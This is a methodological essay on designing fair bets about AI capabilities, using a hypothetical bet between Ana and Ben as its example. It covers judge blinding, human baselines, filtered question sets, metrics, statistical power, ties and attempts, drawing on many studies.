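The penalty makes sense for mathematicians, who would otherwise have to read wrong proofs, but it can cause trouble for a bet. If the bet counts correct answers, a blank can only hurt the side betting on the model, yet the system may leave blanks because the test's scoring rewards them. Siege might have solved four or five problems if its designers had tried to maximise correct answers. Bettors who borrow a test should check that the systems are designed to maximise the number that decides the bet.

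First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and the three scores differed, as the June reports would suggest. Astra got seven problems right, but the referees thought only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. They gave about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative marks for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

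Ana and Ben could do the same with their forty questions. Before sealing the file, the author of the stories could list the facts that any acceptable explanation must get right. One group of judges would check each answer against that list, and another would say which answer they preferred. Ben could then win on preference only with answers that got the story right, and Ana couldn't dismiss a correct answer for sounding like a machine. They would have to decide beforehand whether an elegant answer from the model with one wrong fact beats a clumsy answer from a graduate with none.

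## How blinding and human baselines fail

In Ana and Ben's draft, the judges are not supposed to know who wrote each answer, and the answers of twenty graduates are supposed to show what human readers can do. Both conditions can fail even if nobody cheats, because a judge may recognise the model's style and the graduates may rush.

### The same text under a different label

How much a failed blind matters depends on how strongly judges react to the source. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Each worker compared a human text with a chatbot's text of similar length. The pairs were Wikipedia introductions and rewordings of them, summaries of news articles, or persuasive passages. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

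Haverals and Martin (2025) used the same three conditions in an experiment reported in *The human-authorship halo*. Their 556 readers compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one small incident in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. The readers chose which passage fitted the style better. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

| Task and judges | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, correct labels | AI text chosen, swapped labels |
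|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, crowd workers (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summaries, crowd workers | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion, crowd workers | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Queneau's styles, human readers (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Queneau's styles, AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

With a 50% threshold, Ben would win all four of the human comparisons without labels and lose all four with correct ones.

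Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, puts these effects on one scale:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

By convention, an *h* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The *h* between correct and swapped labels is 0.28 for the readers of Queneau, about 0.68 for the crowd workers who compared rewordings, and 0.70 for the AI models. Replacing Ana's five readers with chatbots would therefore make a leaked label more harmful.

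Readers who rate one text at a time seem to react less. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who teach at business schools, ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people. Telling readers that AI had written a piece lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. One experiment used winning stories from a 2018 to 2022 writing competition, which people had almost certainly written alone. The researchers' *Online Appendix* reports that the stories' appeal fell by 0.393 points when readers believed a model had written them, and by 0.390 when they believed a person had written them with a model's help. A rumour that the graduates had used chatbots could therefore lower their ratings about as much as an honest label would lower the model's.

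A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people a very short story that Claude had written. It scored an average of 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name and 4.52 with Claude's, which is about 4% lower. The sample was too small to distinguish a real penalty of 6% from none. The label did change readers' guesses about how long the story took to write, which were typically about 148 minutes for the human author and six for Claude. Readers who disliked AI were also less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while enthusiasts were equally willing under either name. Ana and Ben could ask candidates for the judging panel about their attitude to AI, among other questions, and exclude those with extreme views.

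### How often judges see through the blind

Hiding the names is enough to blind a comparison if judges can't recognise machine writing, and most people can't. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy mostly clustered around 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Individual results ranged from 28%, among 20 language instructors judging translations, to 100%, among just two poets. Training seems to help only a little. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which it raised accuracy to about 55%.

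Judges who read finished text are worse at telling AI from humans than judges who can ask questions. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, gave 109 students transcripts of Jones and Bergen's earlier Turing tests. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, and the students were right 48.6% of the time. The students judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 78% of cases and real people to be human in 58%. They came from a different population than the interrogators, so the change of format may not explain the whole drop. Still, Ana's judges will also read finished answers, which should make it harder for them to tell which ones are the AI's.

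*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), a large study from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard, is less reassuring. It reports 25,650 tests with 1,126 human judges. The score for detecting machines was the average of the share of human answers judged human and the share of machine answers judged machine, so guessing would score 0.5. Human judges scored 0.57 on image captions, 0.53 on word associations and 0.57 on conversations. A simple statistical classifier scored about 0.78 on the captions without seeing the images. The captions therefore contained many clues that the judges missed and that somebody who knew what to look for might have used.

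Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that some readers can recognise AI writing without being told its source. They hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles, half written by journalists and half by models given the same headline and a target length. Four freelancers who never or hardly ever used chatbots for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about half of the human ones. The majority vote of the other five, who often used chatbots for writing, was wrong on one article out of 300.

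The five looked for favourite words such as "testament" and "crucial", predictable sentence structures, and quotations that all sounded alike. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. The models in this study are now old, and the articles were much longer than a paragraph about a character's motives, so a similar panel might do worse on Ana and Ben's answers. But a literature graduate who edits with a chatbot every day would be an obvious choice of judge, and she may well recognise the model's answers.

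Judges can also learn during the test. The students in the transcript study improved over 50 transcripts without feedback. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that accuracy on news items rose over the first 15 to 20 and fell after about 30, and attributes the fall to fatigue. Its figures need some caution, because it counts 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people but says that everyone made at least five, which would be more than 5,000. In addition, about 98% of its items were machine-written. A judge who compares all forty of Ana and Ben's pairs will read eighty answers, which gives her time to learn the model's habits and to get tired. Ten judges with twenty pairs each would be safer than five judges with forty.

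In December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues showed in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that a judge can now break the blind by pasting an answer into an ordinary chatbot. On about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and misclassified one of 9,687 human texts. Three of the best models could also identify which company's model had written a text at least 97% of the time, if the company was Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

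Well-known human writers can be identified too. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 78% of recent reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. If the baseline consists of famous critics, a judge could find out which critic wrote an answer and grade the critic's reputation rather than the answer. Twenty graduates who have published little are fairly safe, since Claude Opus 5.5 named none of the authors it didn't know in a set of 91 stories.

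### Repairing the blind, and what the repairs distort

Some precautions take almost no effort and don't change what an answer says. The judges can work in a supervised room without phones, and someone can make the punctuation uniform, as the philosophers who tested GPT-3 against Daniel Dennett did. Desai and colleagues list patterns that this would remove, including Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks and Claude's spaces around dashes.

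Not mentioning AI also helps. In one small study that Ramos covers, people identified their conversation partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew it might be a chatbot and 52% of the time when they didn't. Ana and Ben could tell the judges only that several writers had answered each question, and explain the rest afterwards, but this works only with judges who haven't heard of the bet. An organiser could instead tell judges that AI wrote everything, but this lie would lower all the scores, perhaps unequally. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) reports that readers who believed this gave both human and machine texts lower marks for readability.

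Making answers the same length removes an obvious clue to their source, but it can also remove part of what the bet is meant to test. If the limit is 150 words, a graduate with a complicated reading of a character has to cut it, while a model can compress its answer in seconds. Without a limit, judges may reward longer answers for looking thorough. Ana and Ben should choose a limit that a few graduates have tried and found comfortable. They shouldn't expect it to hide the source, since the five frequent chatbot users almost always identified the source of articles with matching topics and similar lengths.

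There is poor evidence that light rewriting by a third party blinds judges when a model does the rewriting. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles, and the panel's vote was still right on all 60 articles in that batch. They then gave another model, o1-pro, a guide to the clues the panel used and told it to avoid them. The vote was again right every time, although one of the five panelists missed every AI article.

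If one model also rewrote the graduates' answers, the prose would be more alike, but a judge might still tell the answers apart by their ideas. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had written a text's prose and who had thought of its content. When a person had the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. Many of those texts had received only light edits, so the figure for a full rewrite could be lower.

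A human editor may hide more. When people retold AI's stories in their own words, Fable still traced 98% of the ideas to AI, but Opus 5.5 managed 64% and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. But an editor changes quality along with style. If the model's answer is right but stilted and the graduate's is elegant but thin, good editing will improve the model's answer more, and Ben will gain from work the model didn't do. That may be acceptable in a bet about understanding characters, but it would ruin a bet about who writes better. Ana and Ben could check for this by having a separate group of judges compare ten of the pairs in their original wording. If the winners often change, the editor has affected the result.

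The graduates' behaviour can also distort the comparison. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared texts by writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with texts by writers who hadn't. The judges picked the warned writer as the human 54% of the time. Graduates who know they are competing with a machine may similarly put effort into sounding human that could have gone into answering the question.

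### Asking the judges to guess

Ana and Ben can measure how well the blinding worked by asking the judges afterwards which answer in each pair came from a machine. Zhu and colleagues asked for this guess before the preference and found that the two were linked. Asking for the guess first makes judges look for the machine in every comparison, so they should record all their preferences before anyone mentions AI.

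Suppose the judges guess right on 70% of pairs. If they toss a coin whenever they don't recognise the machine, they must have recognised it in 40% of pairs. In the label experiments, correct labels lowered the model's share by 16 points in the rewording task and 7.5 points in the Queneau task. If recognising the machine has the same effect as reading a label, it would lower the model's share here by 3 to 6.4 points. A model that deserved 54% would then get between 47.6% and 51%, so Ben might or might not win.

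This is only a rough estimate, because a judge's guess may follow from her preference. Someone who thinks people write better than machines will guess that the answer she prefers is human, even if she recognised neither source. If the model's answers are worse, she will often be right. So a high score on the guessing question doesn't prove that the judges were biased, and adjusting the result for it would give the two sides something new to dispute. It is better to agree beforehand that if more than a set share of guesses are correct, perhaps 75%, a fresh panel will judge the answers again.

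### The choice of people can decide the result

Perfect blinding doesn't help if the model is compared with the wrong people. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, crowd workers scored 35%, GPT-3 45% and experts 90%. If we correct for lucky guesses among the four options, the crowd workers could answer about 13% of the questions, GPT-3 27% and the experts 87%. GPT-3 could therefore answer either twice as many questions as people or less than a third as many, depending on which group a bettor chose as the baseline. The expert figure describes a team of specialists who each answer questions in their own field, since nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects.

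The study of frequent chatbot users is a cleaner example, because people and software did the same task. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text, got about 98% of the 300 articles right. The human figures below are calculated from the error rates that Russell and colleagues published.

| Human baseline | Share of articles right | Does Pangram win? |
|---|---|---|
| Four people with little or no experience of writing with chatbots (60 articles only) | 52% | Yes |
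| Average of the five frequent users | 91% | Yes |
| Best of the five | 96% | Yes |
| Majority vote of the five | 99.7% | No |

Someone who had bet that software would "beat humans" at this task would have won against the best individual and lost against the team. The best individual is also an unreliable standard, because three of the five scored within about one point of each other and luck probably decided which of them came first.

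The gap is even wider for written answers. A model that writes exactly as well as the graduates will beat one randomly chosen graduate's answer half the time, but it will beat the best of twenty graduates' answers to the same question only about 5% of the time (1 in 21).

The choice of judges has a similar effect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human passages to those from models that had only been prompted. Another 516 readers, all college-educated, chose the AI passages for quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained readers may have better taste, or they may have recognised the AI passages and disliked them for being AI-written. Their preferences alone can't show which explanation is right, which is another reason to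 ask judges to guess which passages are AI-written.

### Small, hurried and badly described groups

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists details about human baselines that a bettor should want too. A report should give the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the resources they had and any differences between their test and the model's. If the report summarises human scores in some way other than the average, and differently from the model's, it should explain why.

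A very small group of people makes an unreliable baseline because individual scores vary. If individual graduates' scores typically lie 15 points from the group's true average, the average of three graduates will typically be off by about 9 points, and the average of twenty by about 3. With three graduates, one person's bad day could decide whether Ben wins or loses.

Recruitment is harder to judge from outside. Crowd workers sometimes do about as well as people in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues worried that their online judges would be poor, so they repeated the tests in person and got broadly similar results, though the laboratory judges were slightly better on conversations. But that task needed no special knowledge, and MMLU shows how badly a general crowd can represent specialists. If Ana recruits the graduates herself, she can choose the best students she knows and still accurately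 describe them as "twenty paid graduates".

Humans and AI systems can have different time limits and tools without anyone noticing. To collect human captions, Zhang and colleagues required at least six words and more than four seconds per caption. That is reasonable for a study of imitation, but such captions are weak evidence of how well people can describe a picture. In the same group's live Turing test, the human participants typed on phones, and the judges identified the machine every time. The researchers thought that differences in typing speed and length might have helped the judges. By contrast, mathematicians had the advantage in First Proof's second batch, because only the AI systems had a deadline.

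### When the human answers come from a chatbot

A graduate who answers from home may ask a chatbot. Desai and colleagues examined 1,559 peer reviews that scientific journals published in autumn 2026, and the detection program Pangram labelled 770 of them (49%) as AI-generated. One of the team works for Pangram, and nobody confirmed the label for each review. But the program flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in the team's main test, so most of the 770 reviews probably were AI-generated. If specialists use AI to assess other scientists' work, crowd workers who earn more by finishing sooner probably use it too.

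This contamination of the baseline pulls the result towards a draw. Suppose the model would win a share *w* of comparisons with real human answers, and a share *s* of the "human" answers secretly come from a model just as good. Ana and Ben will then observe

(1 − *s*)*w* + *s*/2.

If *w* is 40% and *s* is 49%, they will see about 45%. Ben still loses on average, but he is now five points from the threshold instead of ten, and with only forty questions he could easily pass it by luck. If the threshold were 60% and the model's score without contamination were 65%, contamination would reduce it to about 58% and Ben would lose a bet he should have won.

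Detectors are a weak defence against a careful cheat. A graduate who takes her ideas from a chatbot but writes them up herself produces human prose, and prose is what Pangram checks. The best models can often spot borrowed ideas in stories, but Gemini 4 Argon managed only 30%, so much depends on the choice of model. Short answers also give any detector less to work with. If Ana can throw out suspicious answers after seeing the scores, she can let the scores influence which answers she calls suspicious.

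Supervising the graduates is more reliable. They can read printed stories in a room and type on computers with no internet connection, which also keeps the sealed questions out of chatbots. If the graduates have to work from home, they can record their screens and keep their drafts. Any rule for excluding an answer should be in the signed terms, and someone who hasn't seen the scores should apply it.

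### What the terms should say about the humans

Ana gains from a strong human group and Ben from a weak one, so every detail they leave open will give one of them something to dispute later.

| Choice | What would help Ben | What would help Ana | A possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which people | Anyone with a degree | Prize-winning critics | Recent literature graduates, drawn by lot from volunteers whom neither bettor recruited |
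| Pay | A small flat fee | A large prize for the best answers | An hourly wage and a bonus for each comparison won |
| Time | Five minutes per question | A week per question | Half an hour to read the story and answer |
| Tools | One reading, no notes | A library and a search engine | The printed story, notes and a dictionary |
| Comparison | One graduate chosen at random | The best of twenty answers, or a team's | One graduate chosen at random |

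The bonus gives graduates a reason to try hard but also makes cheating more tempting, so it belongs only in a supervised test. Ben's choice of comparison stands because the draft claims that the model does as well as literature graduates, which is a claim about typical graduates. If he had claimed that models would read better than any human critic, Ana could fairly insist on a comparison with the best human answer or a team.

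Cost supports the same conclusion. If each of the twenty graduates answers two of the forty questions, they work 20 hours in total, which costs $500 at $25 an hour before bonuses. If all twenty answer every question so that the judges can find the best answer, they work 400 hours, which costs $10,000, ten times the money at stake in the bet.

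## Choosing the metric, the threshold and the number of questions

Ana and Ben's draft sets a threshold of 50% on forty questions written by a hired author. In many quarrels about AI, the sceptic supplies the questions instead, since the sceptic is the one saying what AI can't do, and the score then means something different.

### Questions that today's model fails

Suppose Ana tests today's model on 100 questions and keeps the ones it gets wrong. Some of those are beyond the model, but others it usually gets right and happened to miss. Say the model always fails 20 of the 100 and has a 75% chance on each of the other 80. It will get about 60 right, and Ana will keep the other 40. If she runs the model on those 40 again, it will get about 15 right. It will seem to have improved from 0% to 38%, even though it hasn't changed. A new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses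 will seem to be an even bigger improvement.

Ana's selection makes the model look worse than it is on ordinary questions (38% instead of 60%), which helps Ana if the bet sets a fixed pass mark. It also exaggerates progress, which helps Ben if the bet is about how much the next model improves.

Both problems arose in an argument over GPT-3. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis published *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which reported 157 tests. They had first tried their prompts in AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game answered sensibly and kept no record of them. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 of the tests, but Marcus and Davis called their totals "essentially meaningless".

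In June 2022 Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of the prompts the original had failed. In *My Bet*, the post that announced his wager with Vitor, he scored it at 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 of their examples, including ones the original had got right, and found that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. The newer version also failed a sum about frogs on a log that the older one had got right. Alexander couldn't have noticed this kind of decline, because he had retested only failures.

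Davis and Marcus were right about Alexander's sample, but their own comparison is weak evidence that progress was slow. They had 157 answers in one year and 80 in the other, so the five-point rise has a margin of error of at least 13 points. They also used different settings in the two years and graded the answers themselves.

GPT-4 later answered all 15 prompts that Alexander had quoted from Marcus's articles, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. Some readers suspected contamination, because the prompts were famous by then. One reader reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

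Marcus had meanwhile offered a different bet, quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. A model can solve every problem on an old list and still fail many new ones, so bettors need to specify whether they will use a fixed list or search for new failures.

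Public benchmarks can have the same bias. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,500 very hard academic questions and rejected any that leading models could answer. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. Phan and colleagues took the low scores as a sign of a large gap between models and human experts. The gap probably was large, but the filter would have produced low scores even with a small gap.

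A filter like this also concentrates faulty questions, since a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. If 3% of the keys in a pool are wrong and a model gets 80% of the sound questions right, about 13% of its apparent failures will be errors in the key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had wrong or unphysical reference answers.

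*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of filtering by using each of 18 language models in turn to remove the easy questions from four existing tests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the one used as the filter. Human annotators also disagreed more on the remaining questions. These models are old and small by current standards, but the problem remains. If Ana builds her set against one company's model, Ben can gain an advantage by entering another company's.

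### A random draw, or taking turns

The best remedy is the draft's proposal to have an author with no stake write the questions to a published description, provided nobody runs them on a model beforehand. A lottery can then pick the test from the sealed pool. The result will apply to every question of that kind, not only to the forty in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistics on the same idea, treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set and using the score to estimate how the model would do on the whole set.

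If Ana and Ben can't agree on an author, each can write twenty questions to the same description. Ana will make hers hard for models and Ben will make his easy, but the biases will roughly cancel if they are equally good at it. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), language models took turns setting each other programming questions. The models could write questions that suited their own abilities. Even so, when four models played under five arrangements for sharing information about earlier rounds, the same model always came first and the same one last.

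People with money at stake would probably slant their questions more than those models did. In SKATE, whoever sets a question also has to answer it. Ana and Ben could use a similar safeguard by admitting a question only if a graduate who isn't taking part in the test can answer it acceptably. They should also publish the scores on the two halves separately. If a model got 30% on Ana's questions and 70% on Ben's, its average would be 50%, but the gap would show that Ana and Ben meant different things by understanding fiction.

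### Four metrics

Ana and Ben could score the answers by percentage correct, win rate, rate of serious errors, or the share of judges who mistake the model for a person. In this invented example, a judge gives each answer in five pairs a mark out of 10, and any mark of 5 or more counts as correct.

| Story | Model's mark | Graduate's mark | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | None |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | None |
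| 3 | 8 | 7 | None |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | None |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | The model blames the wrong character for the murder |
| Average or total | 7.4 | 6.6 | Model 1, graduate 0 |

The model has the higher average and wins 80% of the comparisons. But it gets four of the five answers right, while the graduate gets all five, and the model makes the only serious error. Ben would win a bet on average quality or win rate, and Ana would win one on correctness or serious errors. The table doesn't show how many judges the model would fool. A confident, wrong answer about the murder might fool all of them, which is a good reason not to use the number of judges fooled as the metric in a bet about understanding.

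Win rate suits Ben's claim because he said that models explain motives as well as graduates do. If the metric were percentage correct, the graduates' score would need to be reported too. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* points out that a model's score can sound unimpressive even when it beats most or all people.

Serious errors matter most when one bad answer does more harm than several good ones can make up for, as in medicine or law. They are rare, so they are hard to bet on with a small test. If a model makes no serious errors in forty answers, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 7%, since a model with that rate would make none in forty answers about 5% of the time. Ana and Ben could keep the win rate as the main metric and add a limit on serious errors, but the limit would catch only a model that makes them often.

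### Where to put the threshold

The best available model can still fall short of the standard a job requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The outcome of a bet on which model leads that index would therefore be weak evidence of whether any model meets the standard.

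The best threshold for a bet lies between the results the two sides expect. If Ana expects the model to win 40% of comparisons and Ben expects 60%, then 50% is a good threshold. If they expect 48% and 52%, luck will mostly decide the bet, and they would do better to bet on something they disagree about more.

### How many comparisons

A win rate from a small test can be a long way from the model's true win rate. Miller gives the standard error for scores of this kind, where *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of independent comparisons:

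standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured win rate. If the model wins 10 of 20 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, a margin of about 22 points either way. With 40 comparisons and the same win rate, the margin is still about 15 points.

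To work out how many comparisons can tell a true rate of 60% from 50%, Ana and Ben need to fix two risks. The usual choices are a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The second figure is called the power of the test. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so

*n* = [(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

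With forty comparisons, the same test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so the number of comparisons needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 comparisons.

A bet doesn't have to meet a scientist's standard of proof, though, because somebody gets paid whichever side of the threshold the result falls on. Ana and Ben may care more about how often the right person wins. The table gives Ben's chance of winning if he needs at least half of the comparisons and there are no ties.

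| Model's true win rate | 20 comparisons | 40 comparisons | 194 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 45% | 41% | 32% | 9% |
| 50% | 59% | 56% | 53% |
| 55% | 75% | 79% | 93% |
| 60% | 87% | 93% | 99.8% |

Forty comparisons are therefore reasonable if the true rate is near 40% or 60%. If it is 45%, Ben would win nearly a third of the time even though the model is worse than the graduates. Ana might accept that risk for $700, but neither should treat a result close to the threshold as strong evidence about the model.

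Researchers often skip this calculation too. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed papers with human evaluations from a 2019 conference on language technology and found a single power analysis. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that studies of automatic summaries typically use 50 to 100 items. When two systems differed by one or two points on its scale, 100 items gave about 20% power, and 500 gave about 50%. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) found signs that most of the translation comparisons it examined were too small. It explains that power depends on the true difference, the variability of human judgement and the sample size, so anyone who knows two of these can work out the third.

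Bettors can also simulate the whole test, which is easier than adapting a formula to unusual rules. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this before asking people to compare pairs of transcriptions. It defined power as the chance of recovering the correct ranking, which is close to what a bettor wants to know. In the simulations, power was 92% with 80 participants, so the researchers aimed for about 100 and ended up with 106, who made 3,180 judgements.

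### Why five votes are not five results

Extra judges reduce some kinds of error. Suppose the judges have to decide whether an answer contains a factual mistake, and each of them is right 70% of the time. If five judges make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%.

However, judges with the same training may miss the same things. If each judge is right 70% of the time, five judges who always agree are also right only 70% of the time.

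There is a similar problem in counting preferences. Forty questions with five votes each make 200 votes, and somebody might put 200 into the formula for the standard error. But votes on the same pair tend to agree, partly because one of the answers really is better. After the first vote, each further vote on that pair adds less information about how the model does on other questions. If *m* judges vote on each question and the correlation between two votes on the same question is ρ, then

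effective number of votes = votes / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

All 200 votes count if they are unrelated (ρ = 0), but they are equivalent to only 40 independent votes if the judges always agree (ρ = 1).

In OpenAI's GDPval test, two experts who graded the same pair agreed about 71% of the time. If Ana and Ben's judges agree that often, with no ties and about half the votes going to each side, ρ is 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42. Their 200 votes then carry as much information as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.42), or about 75, independent votes, and the result is uncertain by about 11 points either way. With 40 questions, even an unlimited number of judges would raise that number only to 40/0.42, or about 95. To reach 194 with five judges per question, Ana and Ben would need about 104 questions.

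Questions about the same story are also related, because a model that misunderstands the plot may get all of them wrong. Miller describes a reading test called DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger, so those questions are only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent ones. Ana and Ben would therefore get a better test from forty very short stories with one question each than from four long stories with ten questions each. Votes are also related when a judge dislikes the model's style in every pair, which is a reason to spread the work over more judges.

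### Showing that the model is as good as people

Suppose the model wins 9 of 20 comparisons and Ben announces that there is "no significant difference" between it and the graduates. This is true, but 20 comparisons would be too few to show a significant difference even if the model were much worse. If Ben won whenever there was no significant difference, he could improve his chances by asking fewer questions.

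A non-inferiority margin avoids this. Before the test, Ana and Ben agree how far below the human result the model may fall and still count as equally good. If the margin is 10 points, Ben has to show that the true win rate is above 40%, so the whole 95% interval must be above that figure. With 40 independent comparisons, the model would need to win 23. With 194, it could pass with 92 wins (47%).

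This rule puts the burden of proof on Ben. A model exactly as good as the graduates would pass only 21% of the time with 40 comparisons, but about 79% with 194, so Ben has a reason to ask for a larger test. If the bettors can't afford one, they can use a plain threshold and set the odds to reflect the uncertainty. But a plain threshold of 40% is much more lenient than a 10-point margin, since a model with a true win rate of exactly 40% would reach it slightly more than half the time.

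The margin shouldn't be arbitrary, and a pilot comparing people with other people can help to set it. Judges could compare answers by recent graduates with those by people who graduated ten years ago. If the earlier graduates win only 44% of the time and nobody doubts that they understand fiction, it is hard to argue that a model that wins 44% of the time doesn't. Ana and Ben would have to run the pilot and set the margin before they see any of the model's results.

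They should also mix into the final test some pairs in which both answers are human. If judges choose the first answer in 80% of those pairs, they are probably favouring it because of its position on the page. If they confidently identify a machine in many of those pairs, their guesses about the other pairs are weak evidence. The same pairs show how often judges agree about human work. Twenty such pairs would need twenty extra answers, which would add about $250 to the graduates' pay. Twenty pairs are enough to detect a serious fault in the judging, but not a small bias.

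### Ties

The rule for ties can decide a bet, as it would have with GPT-5.2's results on GDPval. If the model wins 14 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 16, Ben wins the bet if ties count as successes (60%). He loses if a tie counts as half a success, as in the draft (47.5%), or if the bettors leave out the ties (14 wins out of 30, or 46.7%).

The definition of a tie matters as much as the threshold chosen for it. Gould and colleagues scored their tournament in two ways. Under the first rule, two models drew if their chances of answering a question correctly differed by less than 5 percentage points. Under the second, each model passed or failed at a cutoff of 55%, and two models drew if both passed. A model with an 80% chance would beat one with a 60% chance under the first rule and draw with it under the second.

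In Ana and Ben's bet, a tie should mean that a judge has read both answers and has no preference. Counting a tie as half a win gives the same result on average as making the judge toss a coin, with less noise. The overall result can also be a tie. If the model is exactly as good as the graduates and no single comparison is tied, it has about a 13% chance of winning exactly 20 of 40. Ben wins in that case under the draft's wording, "at least 50%".

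### Attempts

The best-of-ten rule made Alexander's bet with Vitor much easier for the model. A bet can instead require success on every attempt. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it averages 80% over four attempts, but it gets at least one right 99.8% of the time and all four right only 41% of the time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar pattern with questions that people find easy. They grouped 544 prompts into families of four related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, and at least one right in every family. On average, they got all four right in 85.8% of families. Most of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that gets 97% of prompts right would get all four right about 89% of the time. A bet on what AI can do at its best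 and a bet on whether people can rely on it could therefore have different winners. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's best of four attempts scored above 90% on every set of corrected physics questions, but recommends the average as a better measure of reliability.

Averaging several attempts at each question also reduces the effect of luck without making the test easier. In one of Miller's examples, where two models each answer 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. For Ana and Ben, one attempt is a sensible rule because extra attempts would take up too much of the judges' time. If they allow several attempts and submit only the best, they have to say who chooses it, because if Ben does, the model's score will partly reflect his taste in fiction.

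### Prompts, tools and budget

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, in the organisers' standard software and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. The choice of software would have decided a bet with a threshold of 80%. The higher score is the right one for a claim about what the model can do with expert help, and the lower score is right for a claim about what it does in a setup that is the same for every company.

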